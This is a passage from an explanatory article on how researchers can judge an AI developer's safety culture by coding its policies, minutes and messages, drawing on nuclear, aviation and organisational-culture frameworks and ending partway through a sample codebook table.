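# Assessing an AI developer's safety culture from its internal organisational texts

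## What safety culture is and why texts are used to study it

Safety culture is the set of shared priorities, beliefs and habits that shapes how an organisation deals with danger, especially when safety competes with speed or money. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in 1986 in their report on the Chernobyl accident, and researchers have since applied it to chemical plants, hospitals, aviation and, recently, companies that build advanced AI. They study it mostly through questionnaires and interviews, but they can also use what an organisation writes, including its policies, minutes, incident reports, emails and chat messages. A researcher can sort passages from these texts into defined categories by written rules, a procedure that social scientists call coding, and use the result to judge what the organisation puts first. Texts are only indirect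 evidence of culture, however, so this judgement depends on a series of inferences, and it is easy to skip some of them.

### The definition, and what it leaves open

The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defines safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" through which nuclear safety issues receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention that their significance warrants. The definition covers structures (budgets, training, lines of authority) as well as attitudes. It also requires attention to be proportionate to the significance of each issue, so staff who wrote about safety constantly would still fall short if they wrote only about minor hazards.

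The advisers saw that their idea would be hard to apply. They expected that managers shown a list of good practices would all reply that they already followed them. Nor was it enough to carry out good practices mechanically. Safety also required alertness, judgement and a sense of accountability, which are intangible, so the advisers proposed using tangible signs to test for them. Many of the signs they listed are written or leave a written record: safety as an item on the board's agenda, senior managers' mentions of safety in their communications to staff, the number of pending work orders, the thoroughness of reviews after a significant event and the strength of the response. They called the company's safety policy statement the primary indication of commitment at the top, but they located the real priority of safety in attitudes, decisions and methods of operation. This is the distinction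 between espoused priorities, which an organisation professes, and enacted priorities, which its decisions reveal.

A later leaflet from the IAEA widens the definition from nuclear plants to "protection and safety issues" in general. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a page from the British rail safety body, lists several other definitions, including "the way we do things around here", and concludes that none is universal. Under the nuclear definition, safety culture is something a company achieves, and a reckless company has little of it. If safety culture is the way people do things, every company has one, good or bad. In *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture*, Guldenmund (2010) says the two words fit together badly because the study of culture should be free of value judgements, and safety is a value. A coder therefore has to decide at the start whether to describe a company's safety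 culture or grade it.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on the lessons of past disasters for AI, argues that culture performs no safety action itself but determines which actions people regard as available and legitimate. For instance, it can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to override a senior one. The paper takes up the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers talk about culture as if they could install it like an operating system. Someone reading an organisation's messages can therefore learn about its culture from cases where a junior person objects and from what happens next.

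Safety climate is narrower than safety culture. It is what staff say about the priority of safety at a given time, usually in a survey. Guldenmund recommends the term "climate" for the subject of any study that relies only on self-administered questionnaires. But writers often use the two terms as synonyms, and readers can then mistake a high climate score for a finding about culture.

### Schein's three levels

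The usual way to distinguish culture from climate comes from the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein. His *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010) divides culture into levels by how visible they are to an observer. Artefacts are whatever a newcomer can see, hear or feel, such as architecture, dress, rituals, routines and organisation charts. Espoused values are the beliefs members profess and the reasons they give for what they do. Basic assumptions are convictions that have worked so often that members no longer notice holding them, and anyone who acts on different ones seems foreign or crazy to the group. Schein considers these assumptions the essence of a culture. He places climate among the artefacts, while Guldenmund equates it with attitudes, one level down, so neither counts it among the basic assumptions.

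Texts count as artefacts in Schein's scheme. Schein names charters and published lists of values, and Guldenmund, who adapted the scheme to safety, adds accident and inspection reports, minutes, training manuals, job descriptions and procedures. Texts are awkward artefacts because they often state espoused values. A claim in a policy that safety comes first is weak evidence that it does, but better evidence that somebody in authority thought the claim worth making.

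According to Schein, artefacts are easy to observe but very hard to decipher. The Egyptians and the Maya both built pyramids, but the Egyptian ones were tombs, while the Mayan ones were both tombs and temples. An observer who infers a culture's assumptions from artefacts alone will project their own reactions onto it. Someone who associates informality with idleness, for example, will see a relaxed office as inefficient. Espoused values can mislead because they may not match what an organisation rewards. Hewlett-Packard professed teamwork, but engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

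A further problem with studying texts follows from Schein's idea of an assumption, since people rarely write down what none of them would think to question. Guldenmund describes a study in which Swuste and colleagues counted the word "safety" in the minutes of team meetings over several years and took the result as a sign that safety was not prominent on the agenda. That inference is fair where hazards are present and decisions about them are due. Elsewhere, a low count might mean that the team deals with safety so routinely that the minute-taker leaves it out.

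### From a passage to a verdict

Every assessment that rests on texts therefore needs a chain of four inferences:

1. The passage records a real act or attitude.
2. The act or attitude is typical.
3. The pattern is shared across the group under assessment.
4. The shared pattern affects decisions about safety.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI company writes in a chat channel that the team will skip the last safety test because the launch is on Thursday. A researcher classifies the message as "schedule over safety". What would have to be true for the message to be evidence of a poor safety culture at the company?

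First, the engineer must have meant the message. It could be a joke, or a plan that a manager stopped an hour later. Formal documents can also misdescribe what a company does. Guldenmund reports that Ellenbroek and van den Hende found a statement in a Dutch dairy factory's manuals that the company supervised all work others did for it, but saw no such supervision when they watched contractors work during the installation of a large machine. Intercoder agreement, the degree to which independent coders give the same passage the same code, guards against one coder's quirks but not against assumptions that all the coders read into the text.

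Even if a message shows that a team skipped a test before a launch, the team may have run every test before the previous twenty launches. The messages that people forward, leak and put before courts are the striking ones, so a collection of them doesn't show how often teams skip tests. To find that out, assessors need a set of comparable cases, such as every launch in a period, including the uneventful ones.

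It is harder to establish that an assumption is shared. One team's habit may appal another team, and the people who write most are not a representative sample of the staff. Guldenmund suggests testing a supposed assumption by predicting the situations in which it should show, observing enough of them without disturbing anyone, and then confirming, adjusting or dropping it. Replies are especially useful for this. A thumbs-up from colleagues in reply to the engineer is some evidence of a norm, whereas alarm at the same message is evidence of the opposite norm.

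Enthusiasts for text analysis are most likely to take the last link for granted. Behaviour depends on circumstances as well as culture, and the team may have skipped the test only because the test machine had broken down. What people say can also differ from what they do across a whole organisation. In another study that Guldenmund reviews, Hale and colleagues found that people at one plant spent much meeting time on safety, but hardly any of that discussion led to comprehensive rules or daily practice, so a coder who read only the minutes would have judged the plant favourably.

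An assessor who is 80 per cent sure of each of the four links, given the ones before it, should be only about 41 per cent sure of the conclusion (0.8 to the fourth power). More passages can make the second and third links considerably more certain. They help less with the first link if the coders keep misreading in the same direction, and very little with the fourth unless some of the passages record decisions.

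### Four sorts of text

The strength of each link depends greatly on the intended reader. Published texts, such as safety frameworks and blog posts, address customers, regulators and the press. They are good evidence of espoused priorities and of public commitments that others can hold a company to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 AI companies and gave 8 of them 10 per cent or less for risk culture. Those scores reflect what the companies chose to put in the frameworks, and staff at a low-scoring company may still be careful.

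Official internal texts (policies, minutes, appraisals, formal incident reports) are written for the organisation itself, with auditors in mind. They are closer to decisions, and coders can sometimes find more in them than the writers intended to convey. Guldenmund and a colleague went through the records of two service departments at a Dutch steel company and classified each measure taken after an accident by whether it acted on the hazard, on a barrier, or on the person at risk. The pattern supported their finding that the departments tended to blame the victim and leave the structural problem alone, which probably no policy document there recommended. But official texts also tend to flatter the organisation. At the plant that Hale and colleagues studied, annual appraisals were "satisfactory" or "good" while the shortcomings in safety persisted.

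Working texts are the emails, chat messages and tickets people use to get a job done. Researchers value them because they are dated and because the writer is usually trying to persuade a colleague, with no assessor in mind. A reader can trace a warning from the person who raised it to the person who answered, and then see whether a fix, a delay or silence followed. Guldenmund remarks that where training and rewards have taught people safety well, the little things are revealing rather than the obvious ones, and working texts contain mostly little things. A weakness of these texts is that people who expect a lawyer to read their messages phone each other instead.

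Private texts, such as diaries and personal messages, are the least guarded. They can show what someone feared but did not dare to raise at work. They are also scarce and ethically sensitive to use, and one person's fear is weak evidence of a shared pattern and even weaker evidence of what the organisation decided.

Surveys and interviews are limited because they record espoused values and rely on memory. Guldenmund judges that questionnaires yield "espoused values at best", and attempts to match their scores with outside data have had mixed results. One study of road construction workers found no significant correlation between the climate questionnaire and observed behaviour. When Andersen and Mikkelsen compared injuries that workers reported day by day with those they reported afterwards, they found far fewer injuries in the later reports. A ticket written on the day does not rely on later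 recall. Researchers also cannot go back and survey people about what they thought before a launch that has since gone wrong.

Still, studying texts cannot replace asking workers what they mean. At the steel company, "communication about safety" got the highest score of any factor in the questionnaire, but interviews showed that workers meant there was too much talk about safety and they were fed up with it. Someone counting mentions of safety in the company's emails could also have mistaken frequent talk about safety for a good sign and, without interviews, would have had no way to discover the mistake.

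### Why the question arises for AI developers

Governments and companies have so far tried to manage the risks of advanced AI largely through rules, tests and audits. David Manheim argued early, in the 2023 preprint *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*, that these depend on a culture in which people care about safety. Audits and standards help people who care to act on it, but without that concern most measures turn into box-ticking, and companies avoid the rules or make them useless, as carmakers did when they cheated on emissions tests. He also thought such a culture would be unusually hard to build in AI, because researchers disagree about what the risks are and the worst harms are rare, lie in the future or fall on outsiders. People are therefore seldom reminded of these harms in their daily work, and checklists, which sustain safety habits in other industries, do not fit most of them.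 He added that the field took its norms from universities, where few people consider the risks of their own work, and from start-ups that prize speed.

If Manheim is right, a developer's compliance documents cannot show whether it has a good safety culture, since a box-ticking company would produce them too. Others have concluded that outsiders should examine the culture itself. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) lists safety culture among the operational evidence a developer could give a regulator to show that its risks stay below a set threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that some have called for audits of developers' safety culture to become common practice, and notes that the IAEA visits nuclear sites to review documents and procedures as part of such audits. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also covers risk culture.

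The best-known claim about an AI developer's safety culture came from Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He had co-led its "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his public post: "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He added that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities.

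Leike's post is a published text, and the chain applies to it as to any other. He was well placed to know, and one part of his complaint is concrete. OpenAI had publicly pledged 20 per cent of its computing resources to his team, and Lawfare quotes him as writing that in recent months the team had been "struggling for compute". The pledge is an espoused priority and the allocation is an enacted one, so his claim bears directly on a decision about safety, unlike most remarks about culture. It is less clear whether others shared his view. By August, Fortune (2024) could name eight more people who had left, including the cofounder John Schulman, but people who leave are a poor guide to what those who stay believe. The team's requests for computing time, with the dates and replies, would test the complaint far better than the post can. Those are working texts, which outsiders see at an AI developer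 only through a court disclosure, a leak or access the company grants to an assessor.

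## The frameworks that supply the categories

Even if a court released all of the superalignment team's requests for computing time and the replies, a coder would need categories to sort them, and the choice of categories would decide which features of a reply count as evidence. Safety-specific frameworks describe what careful organisations do, so each of their categories implies a judgement about how good a practice is for safety. General frameworks describe how organisations or nations differ, and leave open whether a difference is good for safety. Most of the people who designed these schemes worked from interviews, surveys, accident cases or committee meetings, so anyone who codes messages has to adapt the schemes.

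### The nuclear lists of traits

Nuclear power has the longest lists of safety culture traits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) sets out what the NRC expects of the organisations it regulates. It defines nuclear safety culture as the core values and behaviours that result from a collective commitment "to emphasize safety over competing goals". It names nine traits: leaders whose decisions show a commitment to safety, prompt identification and correction of problems, personal accountability, controlled work processes, continuous learning, freedom to raise concerns without fear of retaliation, communication focused on safety, a respectful work environment and a questioning attitude. A summary on the agency's website, the NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement*, describes these traits as patterns that emphasise safety, particularly when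 it conflicts with production, schedule or cost. This suggests that coders can learn more from texts written during such conflicts, since even a month of friendly messages with nothing at stake reveals little about any of the nine traits.

The traits came out of negotiation. NRC staff drafted a first set for a workshop in February 2009, and a year later a second workshop brought together reactor operators, medical and industrial users of nuclear material, industry bodies and members of the public. The NRC (2010) published the raw list from the breakout groups, which includes items such as "clear and concise safety and health processes" and lines of authority that everybody understands. The panellists used this material to agree on a definition and a short list of traits. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, then compared the traits with the factors from its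 own safety culture survey, and the NRC reports that the factors supported the traits. Because operators sat on the panel and their own institute ran the check, the list may lean towards traits that operators found acceptable. The list is also only a statement of expectations and is not binding on licensees.

INPO's *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012) adds decision-making as a tenth trait and, more usefully for a coder, splits the ten into about 40 attributes with one- or two-sentence definitions. Several would work as codes with little change. "Challenge Assumptions" covers people who offer opposing views when they believe something is wrong. "Bases for Decisions" covers leaders who explain their decisions in good time. "Conservative Bias" requires staff to establish that an action is safe before they go ahead, rather than prove it unsafe in order to stop. At an AI developer,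 a colleague who asks "what shows that this model is safe to release?" meets that standard, and one who asks "what shows that it isn't?" fails it, though both questions can sound equally diligent in a meeting.

Other attributes do not apply well to AI developers. "Field Presence" means that managers walk around the plant and correct what they see, which has no obvious counterpart in a company where much of the work happens on remote servers. Because the attributes describe ideals, a codebook also needs to define their absence and give examples of it.

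It is also doubtful that such traits are separate. In a survey of 468 workers at a Spanish nuclear plant, a single dimension fitted the answers better than the five dimensions of an IAEA model. The same could be true of the NRC and INPO lists, though they differ from that model. An assessor who finds an AI developer weak on seven traits may therefore have counted one weakness seven times.

### How warnings travel

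The British psychologist James Reason proposed a more compact scheme in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), where he argued largely from accident cases. He thought that a safety culture was in essence an informed culture, in which the people who run a system know what currently threatens it. This requires staff to report their errors and near misses (a reporting culture), which they will do only if they trust the organisation to treat honest mistakes fairly while still punishing reckless conduct (a just culture). The organisation must also be able to pass control to people with the relevant expertise when events move fast (a flexible culture), and be willing to draw the right conclusions and carry out reforms (a learning culture). Because the parts depend on each other, a coder can look for where the sequence breaks, such as when staff report nothing, or when they file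 excellent incident reports but the same fault recurs every quarter.

The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organisations by how they handle information, most accessibly in *A typology of organisational cultures* (2004). In pathological organisations, people use information to gain power, and leaders punish whoever brings bad news. In bureaucratic ones, people keep to their departments and procedures, and managers tend to neglect those who bring bad news. Generative organisations train people to bring bad news and treat failure as a reason to investigate. Westrum developed the types from cases and long observation, without a dataset that readers could re-analyse. Software researchers, notably Forsgren, Humble and Kim in *Accelerate* (2018), have since turned the types into survey questions for technology companies, so some staff at AI developers have probably answered a version of these questions.

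Westrum also listed six ways to respond to an unwelcome signal. Managers can suppress it by attacking the messenger, encapsulate it by isolating the messenger, or use public relations to play it down. They can also make a local fix to the immediate case, make a global fix wherever the problem exists, or inquire into its root causes. These six categories suit individual messages better than his three types of organisation do, because a single reply can be a local fix but isn't enough to classify a whole organisation as bureaucratic. They also come close to what researchers who study institutional failure call corrective culture, the norms that determine whether people raise, hear and fix known problems.

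*Unsafe at any AUC* describes signs of a "no bad news" culture at AI companies that fit the lower half of Westrum's list: managers sideline research on harms, route findings through the legal or public relations department, and recast risks to the public as risks to the company's reputation. In one of the paper's finance cases, Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test showing how badly a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, then changed the core assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that destroyed the bank. A coder who searched the bank's emails for angry replies to the stress test might have found none and missed the important evidence, which was the change to the model.

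Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe's *Managing the Unexpected* (2001) draws its categories from case studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants. Researchers call these high-reliability organisations because they have few accidents although their work is dangerous. The book's five principles are preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, sensitivity to operations, commitment to resilience and deference to expertise. A message that reports a near miss after a successful launch would show preoccupation with failure. An engineer who refuses to dismiss a strange test result as "noise" is reluctant to simplify, and one who asks how the team would withdraw a model from service is thinking about resilience. Sensitivity to operations means knowing what is happening on the front line now, rather than what the plan assumes. Deference to expertise means that whoever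 knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank.

*Unsafe at any AUC* adds that such organisations give people overlapping responsibilities so that they can check each other's work, and that this overlap creates coordination risks. The evidence for the principles is weaker than their popularity suggests, because researchers who only list the habits of reliable organisations cannot tell how many unreliable ones share them.

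### Hudson's ladder

Reason and the psychologist Patrick Hudson extended Westrum's three types to five ordered levels. A pathological organisation cares mainly about not getting caught. A reactive one acts after accidents. A calculative one, which corresponds to Westrum's bureaucratic type, has systems for managing hazards and collects a lot of data. A proactive one looks for problems before they cause harm, and in a generative one safety is part of how everybody works. *The constitution and effects of safety culture as an object* (Henriqson, Schuler and colleagues, 2014) summarises the IAEA's three-stage version as safety through rules, then safety as an organisational goal, then safety through learning.

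Parker, Lawrie and Hudson (2006) interviewed 26 senior executives of oil and gas companies for *A framework for understanding the development of organisational safety culture*, in order to describe the five levels. They asked each executive how an organisation at every level would handle matters such as audits and accident investigations. The resulting descriptions are vivid and easy to turn into codes, but they are based on what experienced executives imagine rather than on tracking real companies as they moved up the levels.

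An assessor using a ladder may also be inclined to put the whole company on one rung. An AI developer could be proactive about the theft of model weights, employing specialists to hunt for intruders, but reactive about harm to users, waiting for complaints. Coding each topic separately avoids this mistake, though the resulting verdict is harder to quote.

### Dimensions without a grade

The first general frameworks compared nations. Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, compared responses across 40 countries using more than 116,000 questionnaires from IBM's staff attitude surveys. In *Culture's Consequences* (1980) he described four dimensions on which the countries differed: power distance (how far people accept that power is unequal), uncertainty avoidance, individualism against collectivism, and masculinity against femininity. He and others later added long-term orientation and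 indulgence. The scores describe countries, and applying them to a person or a firm is a mistake known as the ecological fallacy. A coder can still use them when judging tone, because a mild query may be a serious objection where staff rarely contradict a superior in writing.

Ten years later Hofstede, Neuijen and colleagues (1990) applied the method to organisations, in *Measuring Organizational Cultures*. They studied 20 units of ten Danish and Dutch organisations, holding 180 long interviews and then surveying 1,295 members of staff. The units differed mainly in their daily practices and much less in their members' values, and six dimensions accounted for a large part of the differences:

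- Process-oriented units care about following the routine, and results-oriented units about reaching the goal.
- Employee-oriented units take responsibility for people's welfare, whereas job-oriented units attend only to the work.
- In parochial units people identify with their employer, and in professional units with their occupation.
- Open units welcome newcomers and outsiders, while closed ones are secretive.
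- Control is loose or tight, which shows in punctuality and attention to cost.
- Normative units put correct procedure first, and pragmatic units put the customer first.

The finding about practices is encouraging for work with texts, because practices are more likely than values to leave records. But the analysis used unit averages, so it had only 20 data points, far fewer than the number of questions. The six dimensions summarise those 20 units well, but a different 20 might have produced different dimensions. Neither end of any dimension indicates safety, since tight control, for example, might either protect or cut the time set aside for testing.

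The Competing Values Framework began as a map of how academics think about organisations. In *A Spatial Model of Effectiveness Criteria*, Quinn and Rohrbaugh (1983) asked organisational researchers to judge how similar various criteria of effectiveness were, and mapped the answers. Two of the resulting axes, flexibility against control and internal against external focus, give four types: clan (internal and flexible), adhocracy (external and flexible), market (external and controlled) and hierarchy (internal and controlled). Cameron and Quinn later made the framework into a questionnaire in which respondents divide 100 points among four descriptions of their workplace, so more points for one type leave fewer for the others. A coder of messages can avoid this restriction by letting one message count as both market and hierarchy.

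Frameworks that cannot tell safe from unsafe are still worth using, partly because safety-specific measures sometimes fail to distinguish between groups. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, a conference paper from Brookhaven National Laboratory, reports that a general culture inventory at one plant gave a profile similar to that of a plant in an earlier study, while a scale designed for safety culture did not distinguish groups of staff that ought to have differed. The result comes from a single plant, but it is a reason not to assume that a safety-specific framework will be more informative than a general one.

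The best-known attempt to connect dimensions of national culture with safety culture comes from air traffic management. In *Safety sans frontières*, Reader, Noort and colleagues (2015) surveyed 5,176 operational staff and 1,230 managers in 17 European countries, using a questionnaire designed for that industry. The questionnaire measured the same thing across four regions of Europe and for both operational staff and managers. Scores were highest in the north, lower in the west and east, and lowest in the south, and they were associated with Hofstede's dimensions.

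That pattern has several possible explanations. Northern and southern countries differ in wealth and regulation as well as in Hofstede's scores, and 17 countries are too few to separate these influences. People in different countries may also use a questionnaire's scale differently. The result about the questionnaire is more useful here, because it suggests that one set of categories can work across countries if its designers fit it to an industry. Applying the nuclear traits to an AI developer means moving them to a different industry, a harder test that the study did not attempt. Schein (2014) supports caution here, writing in *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture* that each profession and industry has defined safety culture to suit its own goals, and that the safety problem itself differs greatly between types of industry.

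| Framework | Categories | What its authors built it on, and the unit | What would count in a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC and INPO traits | Nine or ten traits, such as questioning attitude and freedom to raise concerns | Workshops and a survey check; nuclear organisations | A demand for proof of safety before work starts |
| Reason | Informed culture, through reporting, just, flexible and learning cultures | Accident cases; organisations | Someone reports their own mistake and gets a fair reply |
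| Westrum | Pathological, bureaucratic, generative | Cases and observation; organisations | How the recipient treats whoever brings bad news |
| Hudson | Pathological, reactive, calculative, proactive, generative | Westrum's types, plus interviews with 26 oil and gas executives; companies | Whether work on a hazard starts before or after an incident |
| Weick and Sutcliffe | Preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, sensitivity to operations, resilience, deference to expertise | Case studies of reliable organisations | A senior person leaves the decision to the engineer who knows the system |
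| Hofstede, national | Power distance, uncertainty avoidance, individualism, masculinity; later long-term orientation and indulgence | IBM staff surveys; countries | Nothing in a single message, though it can warn about tone |
| Hofstede, organisational | Process/results, employee/job, parochial/professional, open/closed, loose/tight, normative/pragmatic | 180 interviews and 1,295 questionnaires; 20 units of ten organisations | An appeal to procedure, or to the outcome |
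| Competing Values | Clan, adhocracy, market, hierarchy | Researchers' judgements of effectiveness criteria | The reason for a decision: loyalty, novelty, competition or rules |

### One reply under three frameworks

In an invented case, an engineer at an AI company asks for five more days to test whether a new model will help users write malware. Her manager replies: "Thanks for flagging this early. The release board approved the test plan, so we launch on Thursday. Please log your concern and we'll go through it in next month's review. If you find clear proof of a problem before Thursday, call me and I'll stop the launch."

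Under INPO's attributes, the manager's thanks count in favour of "Opinions are Valued", the request to log the concern in favour of "Identification", and the readiness to stop the launch in favour of "Accountability for Decisions". Scheduling the review for next month counts against "Resolution", because the launch is on Thursday. The demand for clear proof counts against "Conservative Bias", because the engineer has to show that the model is dangerous. The message therefore receives three favourable codes and two unfavourable ones, even though it refuses the extra tests. A codebook for such exchanges should give more weight to the sentence that states the decision than to the courtesies around it.

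The reply is bureaucratic in Westrum's typology because the manager neither punishes the engineer nor acts on her warning, but leaves it to a procedure. To decide which of the six responses it represents, the coder has to follow the log and see what happens later. If nobody opens the log again, the manager has come close to encapsulating the concern, but if the review investigates it fully, the response was an inquiry, though a late one.

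Under the Competing Values Framework, the appeal to the release board indicates a hierarchy culture and the fixed launch date indicates a market culture. The coder learns only what sort of reason carries weight in the team, not whether the tests were adequate.

The frameworks differ most clearly on the message's last sentence. By INPO's standard, it misplaces the burden of proof. By Westrum's, it is the best part of the message, because the engineer can still go directly to someone who can act. Under Competing Values, it only indicates where authority lies. Agreement between coders who share a framework does not show which reading an assessor should prefer. For a study of whether warnings change decisions, INPO's burden of proof and Westrum's six responses seem the most promising pair, since both apply to a single exchange.

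### A risk-culture measure for AI developers

The closest thing to a framework written for AI developers is one short measure in the EU's Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the code over several rounds, with comments from companies and civil society. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI as a signatory to the safety and security chapter only. Meta said it would not sign, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

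Measure 8.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to promote "a healthy risk culture", so that the people responsible for managing systemic risks (large-scale risks from the most advanced models) take "a reasoned and balanced approach". This is a weaker standard than the nuclear one. INPO calls nuclear safety the overriding priority, and a balanced approach leaves room for other priorities to win. The measure gives seven examples of indicators, and texts can show some of them much better than others:

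1. **Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.** Memos and recordings of staff meetings show this directly. They show an espoused priority, and staff may have ignored it.
2. **Staff can communicate clearly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them.** Working texts show this best, but if they contain no challenges, a coder cannot tell contentment from fear.
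3. **Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment.** Bonus rules, promotion criteria and reporting lines are on paper. Messages can add whether anyone leaned on an evaluator to change a result.
4. **Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework.** Only a survey can establish this. An internal report of the results is a text, but coding the company's emails is no substitute.
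5. **Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports appropriately.** Tickets show the number of reports, the delay and the outcome. A rising number is ambiguous, as it may reflect more problems or more trust, so the follow-up is the better evidence.
6. **The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year.** One email proves it, and proves little else.
7. **The company does not retaliate against people who take well-founded information about systemic risks to the authorities.** Messages and personnel files can reveal retaliation but can hardly prove its absence, since a manager who intends to punish somebody has good reason not to write it down. The indicator does not mention people who object only inside the company.

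The seven examples are joined by "and/or", so a company need not meet all of them. Unlike the scheme that graded 12 companies' published frameworks, the measure has no scale. It also has no counterpart to "Conservative Bias", so an assessor who wanted to know what happens when a test threatens a launch date would have to borrow a category from elsewhere.

Neighbouring measures fill some of the gap. Measure 8.2 requires a company's management to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing resources to the people responsible for systemic risk, the subject of Leike's complaint about OpenAI. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of key risk management decisions so that they can show them to the EU's AI Office on request. The public will see much less because, as CSET points out, companies need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and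 only under limited conditions.

### Can anyone score a culture?

Many sociologists and anthropologists would object to this whole approach. Henriqson and colleagues describe two camps in the research. Functionalists, who are mostly psychologists, engineers and management scholars, treat culture as something an organisation has, which managers can measure and change. Interpretivists, mostly from anthropology and sociology, treat it as something an organisation does. They think culture emerges from below as people make sense of their work, and that nobody can impose it on them. The IAEA has moved some way towards the second camp. Its leaflet *Culture for Safety* contrasts a compartmentalised view, in which organisations have a safety culture, with a systemic one, in which they "are cultures that differ in their capabilities to fulfil safety requirements".

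A list of shared values assumes that people share them, but Henriqson and colleagues cite research by Richter and Koch, who looked for a unifying safety culture and found three distinct ones. Managers stressed machining time and wastage in one setting and safety in another. A single score for the company would have hidden this conflict. Assessment can also distort the evidence it relies on. In Collinson's study of North Sea oil installations, safety incentives made staff less willing to report. Edwards and Jabs warn that lawsuits push organisations to document everything that might show a good safety culture.

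The critics are also right that managers cannot install a culture by adding its visible parts. *Unsafe at any AUC* gives the example of official dissidents. In experiments, devil's advocates have limited effect when colleagues see their dissent as a formality. The real test, according to the paper, is whether the organisation has agreed beforehand that a certain kind of concern will decide the matter. A coder can look for such agreements, such as a message from March that reads "if the model fails this test, we do not ship", and then check the messages from launch week to see whether the organisation kept the commitment.

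An assessor can score safety culture without believing that culture is a component, however. Suppose engineers at a company made 60 written safety objections in a year, of which 45 received an answer and 12 changed a decision. On either camp's theory, these figures describe the conditions in which the next engineer will decide whether to speak up. Separate figures for each team would keep disagreements visible. INPO treats safety culture as a continuum and advises leaders to watch trends more than absolute values.

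The figures give no guidance on how to improve them. If the company's leaders ordered managers to change 20 decisions next year in response to objections, the managers could easily do so, perhaps by giving way on trivial points, and the number would no longer measure anything useful.

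## How a body of messages is coded, by hand and by machine

To arrive at figures such as 60 objections, 45 answers and 12 changed decisions, somebody has to decide which messages are objections and which replies are answers, and apply the same criteria to the first message and the five-thousandth. *Guide for Collecting and Analyzing Qualitative Data for Safety Culture Evaluations* (Miller, Hammond and Smith, 2016) gives direct instructions for doing this. The guide was written at Oak Ridge Associated Universities, a consortium of American universities, and includes everyday emails among the possible sources, alongside interviews and focus groups. It is only a few pages long, so anyone coding messages has to settle many questions it leaves open.

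### The question, the sample and the unit

A workable question for a coding study specifies an event and a period. For example, how often did the person responsible dismiss safety concerns that staff raised in the eight weeks before a launch?

The sampling frame is the list of material that could enter the sample. Here it would include every channel, mailbox and ticket queue that the launch teams used before, say, the last twelve launches. The assessor should also list what is missing, such as deleted messages and private channels, because whoever chooses what to disclose influences the findings.

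Most messages in any frame are about meetings and broken code. A keyword search filters out many of these, but it can also miss many concerns, because worried people often write "are we sure about this?" and use none of the search terms. Suppose the frame holds 20,000 threads. The team searches for "risk", "unsafe" and "concern", reads the 1,000 threads that come up and finds 150 concerns. It then draws 500 threads at random from the other 19,000 and finds 5 concerns. At that rate of 1 per cent, the 19,000 threads would hold about 190 concerns, so the search probably missed more than it found. The estimate is loose because it rests on only 5 hits, and anything from about 60 to 440 would fit.

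The unit is the stretch of text that receives one code, which can be a message, a thread or a decision. The choice matters a lot for dismissals. In an invented exchange, an engineer writes that the new build refuses a third fewer requests for nerve-agent recipes than last week's did, and that she wouldn't ship it. A product manager replies that everybody is tired of that test set and should focus on Thursday. Two days later someone closes her ticket with the label "won't fix". A researcher who coded each item separately would record a concern, a complaint about a test set and a piece of housekeeping, and would miss the dismissal that they form together. None of the items contains the word "safety", so a count of that word would miss the thread but include a reminder about the safety team's lunch.

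Conversation analysis rests on the same idea. SKYbrary's *Understanding culture and conversation in organisations*, a notice for a webinar on aviation safety, describes it as the study of how words, phrases and grammar shape what happens next. A dismissal involves at least two people, so coding single messages is better suited to other questions. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had language models code each of 2,560 messages separately to study what teachers ask an AI system for, which makes sense because a request has one author.

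For some questions even a thread is too small a unit. If the assessor wants to know whether a launch board understood a hazard, the unit is the launch decision, and the coder has to gather every thread, ticket and meeting record that bears on it. Twelve launches give only twelve units, so percentages mean little and the result is closer to a set of case histories.

### Codes and the codebook

In a deductive scheme, the assessor starts with codes from theory. Miller and colleagues suggest the ten nuclear traits and their attributes as one ready-made set. In an inductive scheme, the assessor derives the codes from what staff write. In the guide's example, workers in a focus group complain that managers talk down to them and "treat us like children". The coder makes that phrase a code and applies it wherever others express the same feeling.

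The guide accepts either approach. A study that will compare teams or companies needs mostly deductive codes, because categories developed separately for each group can't be compared directly. But a coder who looks only for nuclear safety-culture traits could miss that people at a company say "fix it in the next release" when they mean they won't fix it. A sensible compromise is to start with a short deductive list, add codes for patterns that recur in a first reading, and then freeze the list before the main coding begins.

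The codebook turns each name on the list into rules. A full entry for the invented study could look like this:

| Part of the entry | Rule |
|---|---|
| Name | Safety concern raised and dismissed |
| Definition | A person states that a model, system or plan could cause harm, or that a check on it is inadequate. Someone with the power to act on the concern, or to pass it on, sets it aside without dealing with its substance. |
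| Unit | The whole thread with any linked tickets, up to 30 days after the concern |
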